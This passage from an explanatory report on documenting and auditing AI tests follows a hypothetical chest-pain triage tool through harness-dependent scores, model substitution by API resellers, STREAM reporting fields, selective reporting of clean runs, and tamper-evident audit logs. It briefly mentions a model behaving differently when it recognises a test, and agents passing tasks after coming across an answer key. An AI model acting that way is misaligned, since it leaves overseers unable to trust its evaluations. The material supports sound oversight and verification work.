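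A hash shows whether two files differ, but not how much the difference matters. Providers often store a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, which is called quantization. The quantized file has a new hash even if the model behaves almost identically. The record should therefore contain the hash of the file the service loads, rather than the hash of the original.

A very small edit can also have a large effect. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of the weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model. The model's score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Before the edit, it had repeated itself on 93% of the problems until it reached the limit on answer length. But the unedited model scored between 44% and 52% when an independent tester switched off its long "thinking"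 mode, which is off by default. A hash of the weights would reveal the edit but not the change in setting, which made about as much difference to the score.

A matching hash also doesn't prove that the file was running when patients or testers sent their messages. Confirming that requires access to the machine or hardware-backed proof.

### The same model at 70% and 100%

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The gap was wider for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 49.8% against 97.5%.

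The difference lies in the harness, or scaffolding, which here also controls what the model remembers. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, explains the two setups in its September results for an earlier model. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

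| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

One model therefore has scores from 17.5% to 99.9%. The effort setting matters greatly in one harness and hardly at all in the other. In the standard harness, the "low" effort setting did worse than "none", the opposite of what the names suggest. OpenAI's announcement gave the 99.9% figure. ARC Prize published results from both harnesses and now reports them separately because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

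A regulator's choice depends on the hazard. The higher score matters more for deliberate misuse, because a determined user can build a better harness. For the chest-pain tool, the setup that patients get matters more. Puzzle games probably depend on memory more than a single question about chest pain does, so the 30-point gap can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in medicine. A long conversation is more like the games. If testers gave the model the whole conversation but the product supplies only a summary, the test could miss the lost warning in row C3 of the tool's trace matrix.

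A test's scoring can also change. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Anyone comparing two reports would need to know whether each came before or after the revision.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. The announcement included a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick in second place, but Meta had submitted a different version, which it called experimental and had optimised for conversation. People who compared the two noticed that the leaderboard version wrote longer answers with many more emojis.

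LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge for themselves. The version that the public could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so a careful reader could learn that the two versions differed, but not how, because the tested weights were not public. If Meta had published a fingerprint of those weights with the score, anyone who had downloaded Maverick could have seen within minutes that their files did not match and that the ranking was for a different model. The mismatch alone would not have shown which version was safer or more accurate.

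Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation. They propose that independent auditors attach conditions to each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when a condition no longer holds. A configuration record would make this rule workable because it lists what must stay the same, including the supplier's model. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Assurance* that the supplier may update that model without notice.

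### NIST's draft leaves out the system

In July 2026 NIST published AI 300-1, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), as a draft standard. It is voluntary, and NIST plans to submit the final version to the international standards process. The draft has templates for datasets and models. The only required field in the model template is the model's identity, which must be specific enough to determine whether a given model is the one documented. A company that filled in this field properly would avoid the confusion over Llama 4.

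The ARC-AGI-3 gap would remain, because the draft defines a model as only its architecture and weights, which excludes output filters and the harness. Information about evaluations is optional. NIST had considered including whole systems in the project, but its *Extended Outline* (2025) proposed leaving them to later work. NIST considers documentation of whole systems less mature, and it found no principled way to include some components and exclude others.

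The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, disagrees. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports the group's argument that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, and that researchers have already produced several frameworks for documenting systems. A single template for every AI system would be hard to write, but the chest-pain tool is one system with perhaps thirty parts, and device makers already list the parts of more complicated products.

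The draft lets anyone partly remedy this by writing a profile, an extension for a particular domain or level of risk that can add fields and make optional ones required. A medical profile could require the evaluation field and add fields for instructions, safeguards and the harness. But it could not change the basic templates, which would still describe only the model.

### Detecting a swapped model from outside

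Most customers use a foundation model by sending text to a company's servers and receiving a reply. They cannot hash the model's weights because they have no access to them. Researchers have therefore asked whether customers can tell from the replies alone that a provider has swapped or altered the model.

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a statistical test for this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, many times each, and measures how alike the replies are. In simplified form, the test compares:

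D = S(service, service) + S(reference, reference) − 2 × S(service, reference)

Here, S is the average similarity between two replies, one from each of the named sources. If both sources produce the same distribution of replies, D should be close to zero. The tester works out how large D could get by chance and flags a difference only if D is above that level.

With about ten replies per prompt, the best version of the test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied it to 31 commercial offerings of four Llama models and found that 11 gave replies that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Quantization or a different default setting could cause such a difference, so the result does not show that the providers were cheating. The test also doesn't measure whether an altered model is worse.

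Later work found that outsiders can detect model changes less reliably in some cases and more reliably in others. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) examined providers who substitute a different model and try to avoid detection. Tests that rely only on text did poorly when the substitute was a quantized copy of the original, or when the provider used it for only some requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) used the probabilities that some services report alongside each token. The researchers repeatedly requested a single token and could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. However, many services do not report these probabilities, and the method can show that a model has changed since an earlier date but not which model it is.

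*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 resellers that claim to give access to well-known commercial models and that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. It audited three of them closely. In about 46% of the tests meant to identify a model from its replies, the model did not match its advertised name. Three resellers are a small sample, and resellers have more reason to cheat than a developer selling its own model. The finding still matters for test records because a tester can honestly write down the name of a model that never ran.

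For the chest-pain tool, these methods would work best for detecting that something had changed. The maker could save thousands of replies from the approved version and compare new replies with them. A regulator could do the same without seeing the weights, if it had collected replies at the time of approval. If the replies differed, somebody with access to the provider's records would still have to find out what had changed.

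### Why the same input can give a different answer

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token instead of choosing at random, but the output can still vary because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model performs billions of such additions for each token, and doing them in a different order can slightly change the scores.

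The order of the additions depends partly on other customers' requests. To save time, a server processes requests from several people in a batch, and the batch size can affect how the chips divide up the additions. Usually this makes no visible difference. But when two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their ranking, and everything the model writes afterwards is then based on a different token.

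Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate trial with a smaller model, the fix lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42, even after some work to speed it up.

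That example is harmless because both birthplaces are correct, but scores can change too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that the accuracy of one small reasoning model at temperature zero varied by up to 9% depending on the type and number of chips and the batch size. The configuration record should therefore include hardware, even though few software engineers would think to list it for an ordinary program.

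### What a repeat test can show

Some parts of an AI test can still meet the older standard of giving an identical result when rerun. Zhao fixed the version of every component of a small program that checks agents' permissions, reran it in a fresh installation and reproduced the output exactly. That program applies fixed rules and uses no live language model. The software that scores the chest-pain tool's saved replies should be just as repeatable, so a reviewer who gets a different score from the same replies has found an error.

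When a test is repeated with new replies from the model, "reproducible" has to mean that the repeat gives the same distribution of results within a stated error. Suppose the tool gave wrong advice on 2 of 500 messages, and a second laboratory with the same configuration record finds 5 failures in 500. If nothing had changed, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 45% of the time, so the results are compatible. If the second laboratory had found 12 failures, the probability would be only about 1%, and someone should look for a difference between the setups.

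Compatible results can still differ by too much. The failure rates in the first comparison are 0.4% and 1.0%, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.4 percentage points better to 1.6 points worse for the second setup. The laboratories therefore could not rule out that it fails one or two more patients in every hundred. That could be unacceptable for a tool that might tell someone having a heart attack to rest.

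The maker should therefore state the largest acceptable difference before the repeat and use enough messages to detect it. It should also keep the result for each message, because the totals can hide a change. Two runs might each have five failures. If all five in the second run were on messages from patients who describe a weight on the ribs, and none in the first were, the tool has probably changed in a way that matters.

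## The test report

The configuration record shows what a company tested, and the test report describes how the company tested it and what happened. Work on a medical device's test report begins before the test, because ISO 13485 requires the manufacturer to plan each verification in writing. The plan, which engineers usually call the protocol, states the method, the acceptance criteria and, where appropriate, the statistical technique and the reason for the sample size. Engineers then follow the protocol, write each observed result beside the expected one and record a pass or a failure.

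If the infusion pump's battery dies at entry 97 of the 180 in test T1, and the engineer changes it and carries on, she records this as a deviation, with her reason for thinking it harmless. A second person decides whether to accept the reason. If the pump had accepted a rate it should have refused, and the company still wanted to sell it, the fault would go on the file's list of known faults, with how the engineers found it, its cause if they know it, and the company's reason for leaving it in. The tester and the reviewer then sign and date the report. The dates matter as much as the names because they show whether the acceptance criteria were set before the test.

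*MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models in high-stakes fields, describes a test its creators ran on their own system without setting a minimum score for each quality in advance. The system, which wrote reports on statistical results, averaged 0.92 across the qualities they graded. With a minimum of 0.80 for each, it would have failed on comparing methods and on stating limitations. The chest-pain tool could have a similar average if excellent scores on single messages offset a poor one on long conversations.

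The test report also needs a rule for missing results. Zhao proposes three verdicts for a claim that an agent always follows a policy: supported, contradicted, or undecidable because a required record is missing. If a crash loses 12 of the chest-pain tool's 300 replies and the other 288 are correct, the tool missed between 0 and 12 heart attacks, so it would be wrong to report "no misses."

### The fields in STREAM

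*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed list of what an AI test report should contain. It proposes a reporting standard for benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard, revised after comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society, has 28 criteria, some of them alternatives. A scorer awards one point, half a point or nothing for each.

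Most of the criteria also suit other subjects. This table applies them to a test of hazard C1, false reassurance, using invented entries. In the example, a model graded all the replies, and nurses regraded a sample.

| Group | What the report should give | Entry for the chest-pain tool |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The ability measured and the threat it bears on | Advising an ambulance when a patient describes a heart attack |
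| | Scores that would rule the danger in or out, and when testers set them | No misses in 300 rules out a miss rate above 1%; set on 2 March, before testing |
| | A sample question and answer, and whether it is typical | "Weight on my ribs since lunch, bit sweaty"; call an ambulance; harder than most |
| Construction and grading | Number of questions, and how testers chose any subset | 300, the full set |
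| | Answer format, scoring, and departures from the test's usual method | Free text; a first reply without ambulance advice is a miss |
| | Who wrote the answer key and who checked it | Two cardiologists wrote it; a third checked it |
| | Human graders: number, qualifications, recruitment | Six emergency nurses from two hospitals |
| | Their instructions, blinding, and how they settled disagreements | Nurses did not see the model's grades; a cardiologist settled disputes |
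| | How often they agreed | On 98 of 100 replies |
| | Grading model: name, version, changes | Version 5.1, unmodified |
| | Its instructions, and how many gradings it gave each reply | Full text attached; majority of three |
| | Whether anyone checked it against people | It matched the nurses on 97 of 100 |
| Elicitation | Exact version tested, and how it differs from the released one | Tool 3.2, identical to the version on sale |
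| | Active safeguards, and attempts to get round them | Output filter on; no attempts, because the test concerns ordinary use |
| | Prompts, tools, settings, limits and effort | Standard instructions; temperature 0.5; one reply for each message |
| Performance | A suitable summary of the scores | No misses |
| | Margin of error and number of runs | Upper 95% limit of 1%; one run |
| | Results under changed conditions | Filter off: four misses |
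| Baseline | Human comparison: number, qualifications, recruitment | 12 telephone triage nurses from one service |
| | Their scores, and differences from the model's test | Nine misses on the same messages |
| | Their time, resources and incentives | Three minutes a message; hourly pay |
| | If there is no human comparison, the reason | Not applicable |
| | Another reference point in its place | Not applicable |
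| Interpretation | The conclusion, and which evidence led to it | Suitable for English-speaking adults; this test and a patient study |
| | Results that would have changed the conclusion, and any advance registration | Any miss; lodged with an outside laboratory on 2 March |
| | A forecast of near-term performance | A new model from the supplier in May may change the results |
| | Time the safety team had before release | 15 working days |
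| | Disagreements and uncertainties | One cardiologist thought 300 cases too few |

The forecast makes more sense for tests about weapons than for tests about chest pain, since users often find ways to get more out of a model after its release. The last two entries have no real equivalent in a device test record, but they help a regulator see where to ask questions, for example when the safety team had two days or a cardiologist objected.

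STREAM measures only reporting. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report could meet the standard even if its tests were badly flawed, as long as a reader could see the flaws. They count only what appears in the report, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that readers would have to look up elsewhere. They allow a developer to show dangerous details to an independent body and print that body's statement instead. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), advice from an industry association, also recommends printing one sample question, with hazards such as the name of a virus blacked out.

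The standard covers benchmarks but not red teaming or human studies. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, also excludes red teaming, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. The red-team exercise in row C4 of the chest-pain tool's matrix therefore has no comparable list of fields, although most of STREAM's questions about versions, safeguards and effort would apply to it.

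### Elicitation as evidence

A failure to find dangerous abilities means little unless the report records how testers tried to elicit them, just as a leak test on a catheter means little unless the engineer records the pressure. If testers get a model to plan a working attack, one transcript proves that it can, whatever method they used. If they get nothing, the same low score could mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that it refused, or that the testers asked badly.

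McCaslin and colleagues want the test report to record what the testers tried. It should include the prompts and how the testers developed them, the tools they gave the model, how many answers they sampled, and whether they kept only the best. It should also describe the data for any further training they did and state how many questions the model refused. In an invented example of good practice, six researchers spend eight weeks on elicitation (trying to draw out the model's full abilities) and let the model work for 120 seconds on each answer, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary customers.

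Switching off the safeguards does not replace this work. In two of OpenAI's biology and chemistry tests, a model with its safeguards scored higher than the version without them, perhaps because the training that removed the refusals also damaged the model's abilities. A report that covers only one version could overstate or understate what the model can do.

A 2026 report by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has some of the necessary detail. Its testers ran four sets of questions on the later of two pre-release checkpoints (saved versions of a model), and they name the reasoning setting. Developers often publish less because a full account of how testers got round the safeguards would help attackers, and because some techniques are commercially valuable. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest giving the full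 account to a third party, who can state publicly whether it meets good practice.

Suppose testers looking for bad advice try to talk the chest-pain tool out of telling patients to call an ambulance, using a kind of argument that works once in 1,000 conversations. A hundred attempts would all fail about 90% of the time. A report that the testers could not make the tool withdraw its advice is therefore weak evidence if they tried for an afternoon, and much better evidence if they made several thousand varied attempts. Even then, a model that recognises a test may behave differently with patients.

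### Tracing a score back to its source

Scores are often cited without the test report behind them. The same result may appear in a system card, on a leaderboard and in a blog post, under different names and with different settings. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a system to reconnect such scores with their details. They reviewed 52 papers, interviewed 12 people who produce or use evaluations, and arranged the information by stage: design, preparation, execution, later maintenance and publication.

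Their main addition to a list of fields is a path for each score. It runs from a family of benchmarks, through any composite index, to the individual benchmark, the part of it that testers used and the scoring rule. In their example, a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" means accuracy on the advanced part of one version. Similarly, "99% on chest pain" might mean that the tool mentioned an ambulance anywhere in its reply to 99% of the English messages.

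Software then records who reported each score and flags missing settings, incomplete documentation and differences in setup that would prevent a fair comparison. A reviewer could use the last flag to see that two suppliers had tested their models under different conditions.

Official guidance in the United States is less settled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026 and acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A companion document on statistics, AI 800-3, came out in February and is relevant to how much a clean test can prove.

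### What 300 correct answers prove

Suppose the chest-pain tool gives the right advice on all 300 heart-attack messages. The company cannot conclude that its miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is p, and the cases are independent, the probability of no misses in n cases is:

P(no misses) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.00994, or about 1%. At any higher rate, a clean run would be even less likely. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives approximately the same limit, so the company would need about 3,000 clean cases to support a limit of 0.1%. If 10,000 people having a heart attack used the tool in a year, a 1% miss rate would mean wrong advice for 100 of them, compared with 10 at a rate of 0.1%.

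A rule of no misses in 300 cases can also fail good tools. One with a true miss rate of 0.1% would fail 26% of the time, and its makers would want to try again. They could instead plan to run 473 cases and allow one miss, which supports the same 1% limit and would pass the good tool 92% of the time. But they have to choose this plan before testing starts. If they start with 300 cases and extend the test to 473 only after seeing a single miss, a tool with a 1% miss rate gets two chances, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.5%.

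This arithmetic assumes 300 separate cases. If the company wrote 30 messages and sent each one ten times, it would have 300 replies but might have little more than 30 cases' worth of evidence. If the tool always handles a given message the same way, the upper limit after 30 clean messages is 9.5%. In AI 800-3, NIST recommends analysing such data with a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical model that can separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. On results from 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks, this method often estimated the uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

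The limit also applies only to the kind of message in the test. In the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI warns that the reported error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", because its staff chose conversations that earlier models had handled badly. A test set of textbook heart attacks would instead understate the error rate in ordinary use.

Zhao also recommends comparing a test result with a trivial baseline, which here is a program that tells everyone to call an ambulance. That program would miss no heart attacks in 300 cases, or in 3,000, so the report needs to show the false alarms from row C2 beside the misses.

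### Ten attempts and one report

A tool with a true miss rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of a clean run of 300. If the company repeats the test with new cases, the chance of at least one clean run in ten is:

1 − (1 − 0.049)¹⁰ = 0.395

If a model misses 1% of cases and a company runs a 300-case test ten times, the chance of at least one run with no misses is about 40%. The company could then report only the clean run, and every statement in its report would be true. A reader who had all ten runs would see roughly 30 misses in 3,000 cases and recognise the clean run as luck.

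Drug makers call it "testing into compliance" when a laboratory tests a batch of tablets, gets a result outside the permitted range, and tests again until it gets one inside. In 1993 a US federal court ruled against Barr Laboratories, a maker of generic drugs, in a case largely about such retesting. Under later FDA guidance, laboratories must investigate the first failure. They may throw out the result if they find a laboratory error, such as a wrong dilution, but they must keep the record of the result. They must also set the maximum number of retests in advance.

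The same rules would work for AI tests. An engineer could discard a run because the server timed out halfway through, and document the reason in two lines, but could not discard a run because the score was disappointing.

The best evidence of selective reporting in AI comes from LMArena, the leaderboard where Meta entered its special version of Llama 4. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of its comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that LMArena let some companies test several unnamed models privately and publish only the score they preferred. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 such models from Meta, 10 from Google and none from universities.

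They then measured how much a second attempt could help. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could explain the gap, yet four other models ranked between the two copies. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. A company that could keep the higher score would have gained those places by submitting twice.

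Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. LMArena replied that it invited all developers to submit models, and that one company's decision to test more of them was not unfair to the rest. That does not resolve the statistical problem, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high no matter who is allowed to collect them.

Choosing the best of several versions is ordinary engineering. The makers of the chest-pain tool may write ten sets of instructions, try each on the same 300 messages and keep the one with the fewest misses. Its lead will be partly real and partly luck. They can find out how much is real by testing the winner once on messages they didn't use to choose it, and reporting that score.

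STREAM requires a company to report the number of runs behind its published figures, but it would not catch a company that left other runs out of the report. A regulator would also want the report to state how many versions the company tested and how many runs it started, including those it abandoned. The regulator would have to check those numbers against the company's logs.

### How complete published reports are

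Reed and colleagues used STREAM to score the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these three because they were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two analysts scored each criterion separately and all three authors settled the differences. They then invited the companies to object. All three authors had also helped write STREAM, which came out after the system cards.

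Of the 23 criteria in their count, at least one card fully met eight and partly met another eight. Individual tests did worse.

| System card | Criteria at least partly met, for its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

No card met the remaining seven criteria. These included a full account of elicitation, a statement of what results would have changed the conclusion, and a sample question, which the industry's own association had recommended in March that year.

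Two of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and the chart showed steady improvement. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others, though in one case the experts had taken a harder version. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, using a version with one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version in which a model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1, an improvement that did not show up on the easier version.

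Three cards from 2025 do not represent the whole industry in December 2026, and Reed and colleagues thought reports were becoming more detailed. Other surveys have covered more models in less depth. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) used language models to score the public documentation of 50 models against a list of 23 topics, for less than $3. The best developers scored about 80% and most scored below 60%. The largest gap in the documentation was deceptive behaviour. Because language models did the scoring, the overall pattern is more reliable than any single score. The project also found information about model usage under 97 different headings, so a regulator comparing documents would first have to find where each one puts it.

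Reuel and colleagues examined about 100,000 published scores for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the source omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider both reported the same test, the developers supplied none of those settings and the outsiders supplied 16.6%. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party reported a score. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases. The project's live site, EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, now covers more scores and gives a lower figure for missing settings, 78%. The most common omissions are the limit on output length and sampling settings such as temperature.

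Public reporting on AI medical devices is not much better. In 2025 researchers scored the public summaries of 1,012 AI devices that FDA had reviewed up to December 2024, checking each for 17 kinds of information about the model and its performance. The average score was 3.3, and it had risen by only 0.88 points since FDA and its partners published principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021. Nearly half the summaries mentioned no clinical study, and more than half gave no measure of performance. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that fewer than a fifth of the 168 devices from 2024 had disclosed complete figures for sensitivity (the share of sick patients a device catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears).

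These studies measured what the public can read, whereas an FDA reviewer sees the whole file. *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices* argues that people often confuse the two and take a thin summary as proof of thin testing. The objection is fair, and it also applies to system cards, since a developer may have done careful work and published little of it. But it doesn't answer every concern. HealthDay reported in August 2026 on a study by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues that searched trial registers and medical journals for 1,357 AI devices. They could link only 2.5% to a registered prospective trial, and just three studies had measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Confidential results could fill some of that gap, but large patient trials usually leave a public trace.

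The practical difference is that FDA can refuse to clear the chest-pain tool until its maker supplies the missing results, whereas nobody had that power over a foundation model for most of the period these studies cover.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document the results. Those duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta declined to sign and has to show compliance another way.

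Signatories to the code's safety chapter send a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office by the time they release a model, with a short extension in some cases. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and covers the evaluations behind that judgment. The code calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random choice is a useful safeguard because a developer could otherwise pick flattering examples. The public may see only a summary, and only where publishing it would help to assess or reduce the risk.

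California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes the nature of the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The law does not require fields like those in STREAM, so a developer could comply without reporting a margin of error or the number of runs.

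New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law.

All three focus on disasters. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the European code concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. A model developer can meet all these duties without testing the model's advice about chest pain. Device law requires the company that builds the tool to produce those test results itself.

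## Audit logs of the testing

If the maker of the chest-pain tool ran its test ten times and published one clean run, a reviewer who saw only the test report couldn't tell. The reviewer would need an audit log to check the number of runs. An audit log is a time-stamped record of who or what took each action, kept so that later edits are visible. The term in US record rules is "audit trail".

Logs also show how an agent got its score. Benchmarks for AI agents usually report only whether the agent passed or failed each task, so an agent that solved a problem would get the same score as one that came across the answer key. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes this pass-or-fail reporting as a threat to the credibility of the results.

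### What US record rules require

A company that keeps FDA-required records on a computer must follow Part 11 of title 21 of the federal regulations. *Controls for closed systems*, in the government's online edition of the regulations (eCFR), contains the main clause on audit trails. Suppose a nurse marks one of the chest-pain tool's replies as a miss, and an engineer later changes the grade to "correct". The software must automatically record the change with its date and time, and keep the old grade readable. The company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the grade, and FDA may inspect and copy it. Other clauses limit access to authorised people and hold individuals responsible for what they do under their electronic signatures.

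FDA enforces this less strictly than the wording suggests. After companies objected that broad readings of Part 11 would raise costs and discourage new technology, the agency issued *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003). Under that guidance, it reads Part 11 narrowly and does not intend to act on a breach of the audit-trail clause alone. It still enforces the underlying record rules, including any that require a date or forbid hiding an earlier entry. It considers audit trails particularly appropriate where people create, change or delete regulated records in their normal work, as the nurse and the engineer do. FDA expected to revise the regulation, but the clause was still in force in June 2026.

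Part 11 applies to electronic records that another FDA rule requires or that a company submits to the agency under the laws FDA enforces. The maker of the chest-pain tool must keep records of its verification tests, so Part 11 covers those records if they are electronic. It doesn't cover safety-test records that the model supplier keeps for itself, because no FDA rule requires them and the supplier doesn't submit them.

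FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity for drug makers has a useful list of what a good record needs. The record must show who made it, be legible and accurate, and be made at the time of the work, and the company must keep the original or a true copy. FDA also objects to shared logins, because the log can't show which person used the account. AI testers often start their runs from a team account and would have to switch to individual ones.

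In 2005, FDA inspectors at Able Laboratories, a New Jersey maker of generic drugs, compared the data on the laboratory's computers with the results in its notebooks. The two disagreed, and failing results were missing from what the company had reported. The findings led Able to recall all its products, stop production and file for bankruptcy that July. The original data had remained on the computers, but the company's quality staff had not routinely checked them.

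### What to log in an AI test

Engineers already use software that records the settings and scores of AI experiments, but it often leaves out who approved a decision and why. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording all of this in one log. Small programs in each system send events as they happen to an append-only store, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Auditors search the store through a separate interface. Each approval or waiver gets its own entry, with the reason for it and the limits on it. Ojewale and colleagues have released a Python library that implements the log.

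In one hypothetical case, a hospital introduces an AI assistant that drafts doctors' notes. Months later, the hospital notices that some patients with abnormal results have waited too long for follow-up. Investigators need to know which version was running at each visit, what its instructions were and how often doctors accepted its drafts almost unchanged. In many organisations, that information is scattered across suppliers' documents, tracking tools and emails.

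For the chest-pain tool, three entries from one morning of testing might be:

- 09:14. Priya Shah starts run 7 with message set 6 and tool version 3.2.
- 09:31. The server times out after 140 messages.
- 09:40. Tom Reid discards run 7 because of the server fault.

A reviewer can check whether Reid's reason was good or merely convenient, because the entry identifies the run and the log still contains its 140 replies.

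### A hash chain with three entries

An append-only store is only as good as the people who run it, since an administrator can usually change the underlying files. A hash chain makes such a change visible. It uses the same calculation that produces a fingerprint of a model's weights, but each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

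Here H is the hash calculation and h is the resulting string. This example shortens the strings to four invented characters.

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March, 300 messages, 3 misses | None | a41c |
| 2 | 3 March, 300 messages, 4 misses | a41c | 7e90 |
| 3 | 4 March, 300 messages, 0 misses | 7e90 | c25d |

If someone changes the 4 misses in entry 2 to 0, anyone who recalculates that entry's hash will get 1b3f, which does not match the stored 7e90. If the forger replaces 7e90 with 1b3f, entry 3 no longer fits, because its hash depends on 7e90. The forger can recalculate entry 3's hash too, which makes the chain consistent again, but it will then end in a different hash, such as 88f2. Someone outside the company who received c25d on 4 March would notice the difference. Without that outside copy, known as a checkpoint, the forged chain would pass every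 check.

Now suppose the company never writes entries 1 and 2. It sets its software to log a run only when an engineer clicks "save", and she clicks it only on 4 March. The chain has one entry, with no misses. Its hash is correct and the outside checkpoint matches, but the two bad runs don't appear anywhere in the log. A hash chain protects only the entries that were written, so a regulator can't use it to confirm that the company logged every run.

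### What a claim must fix in advance

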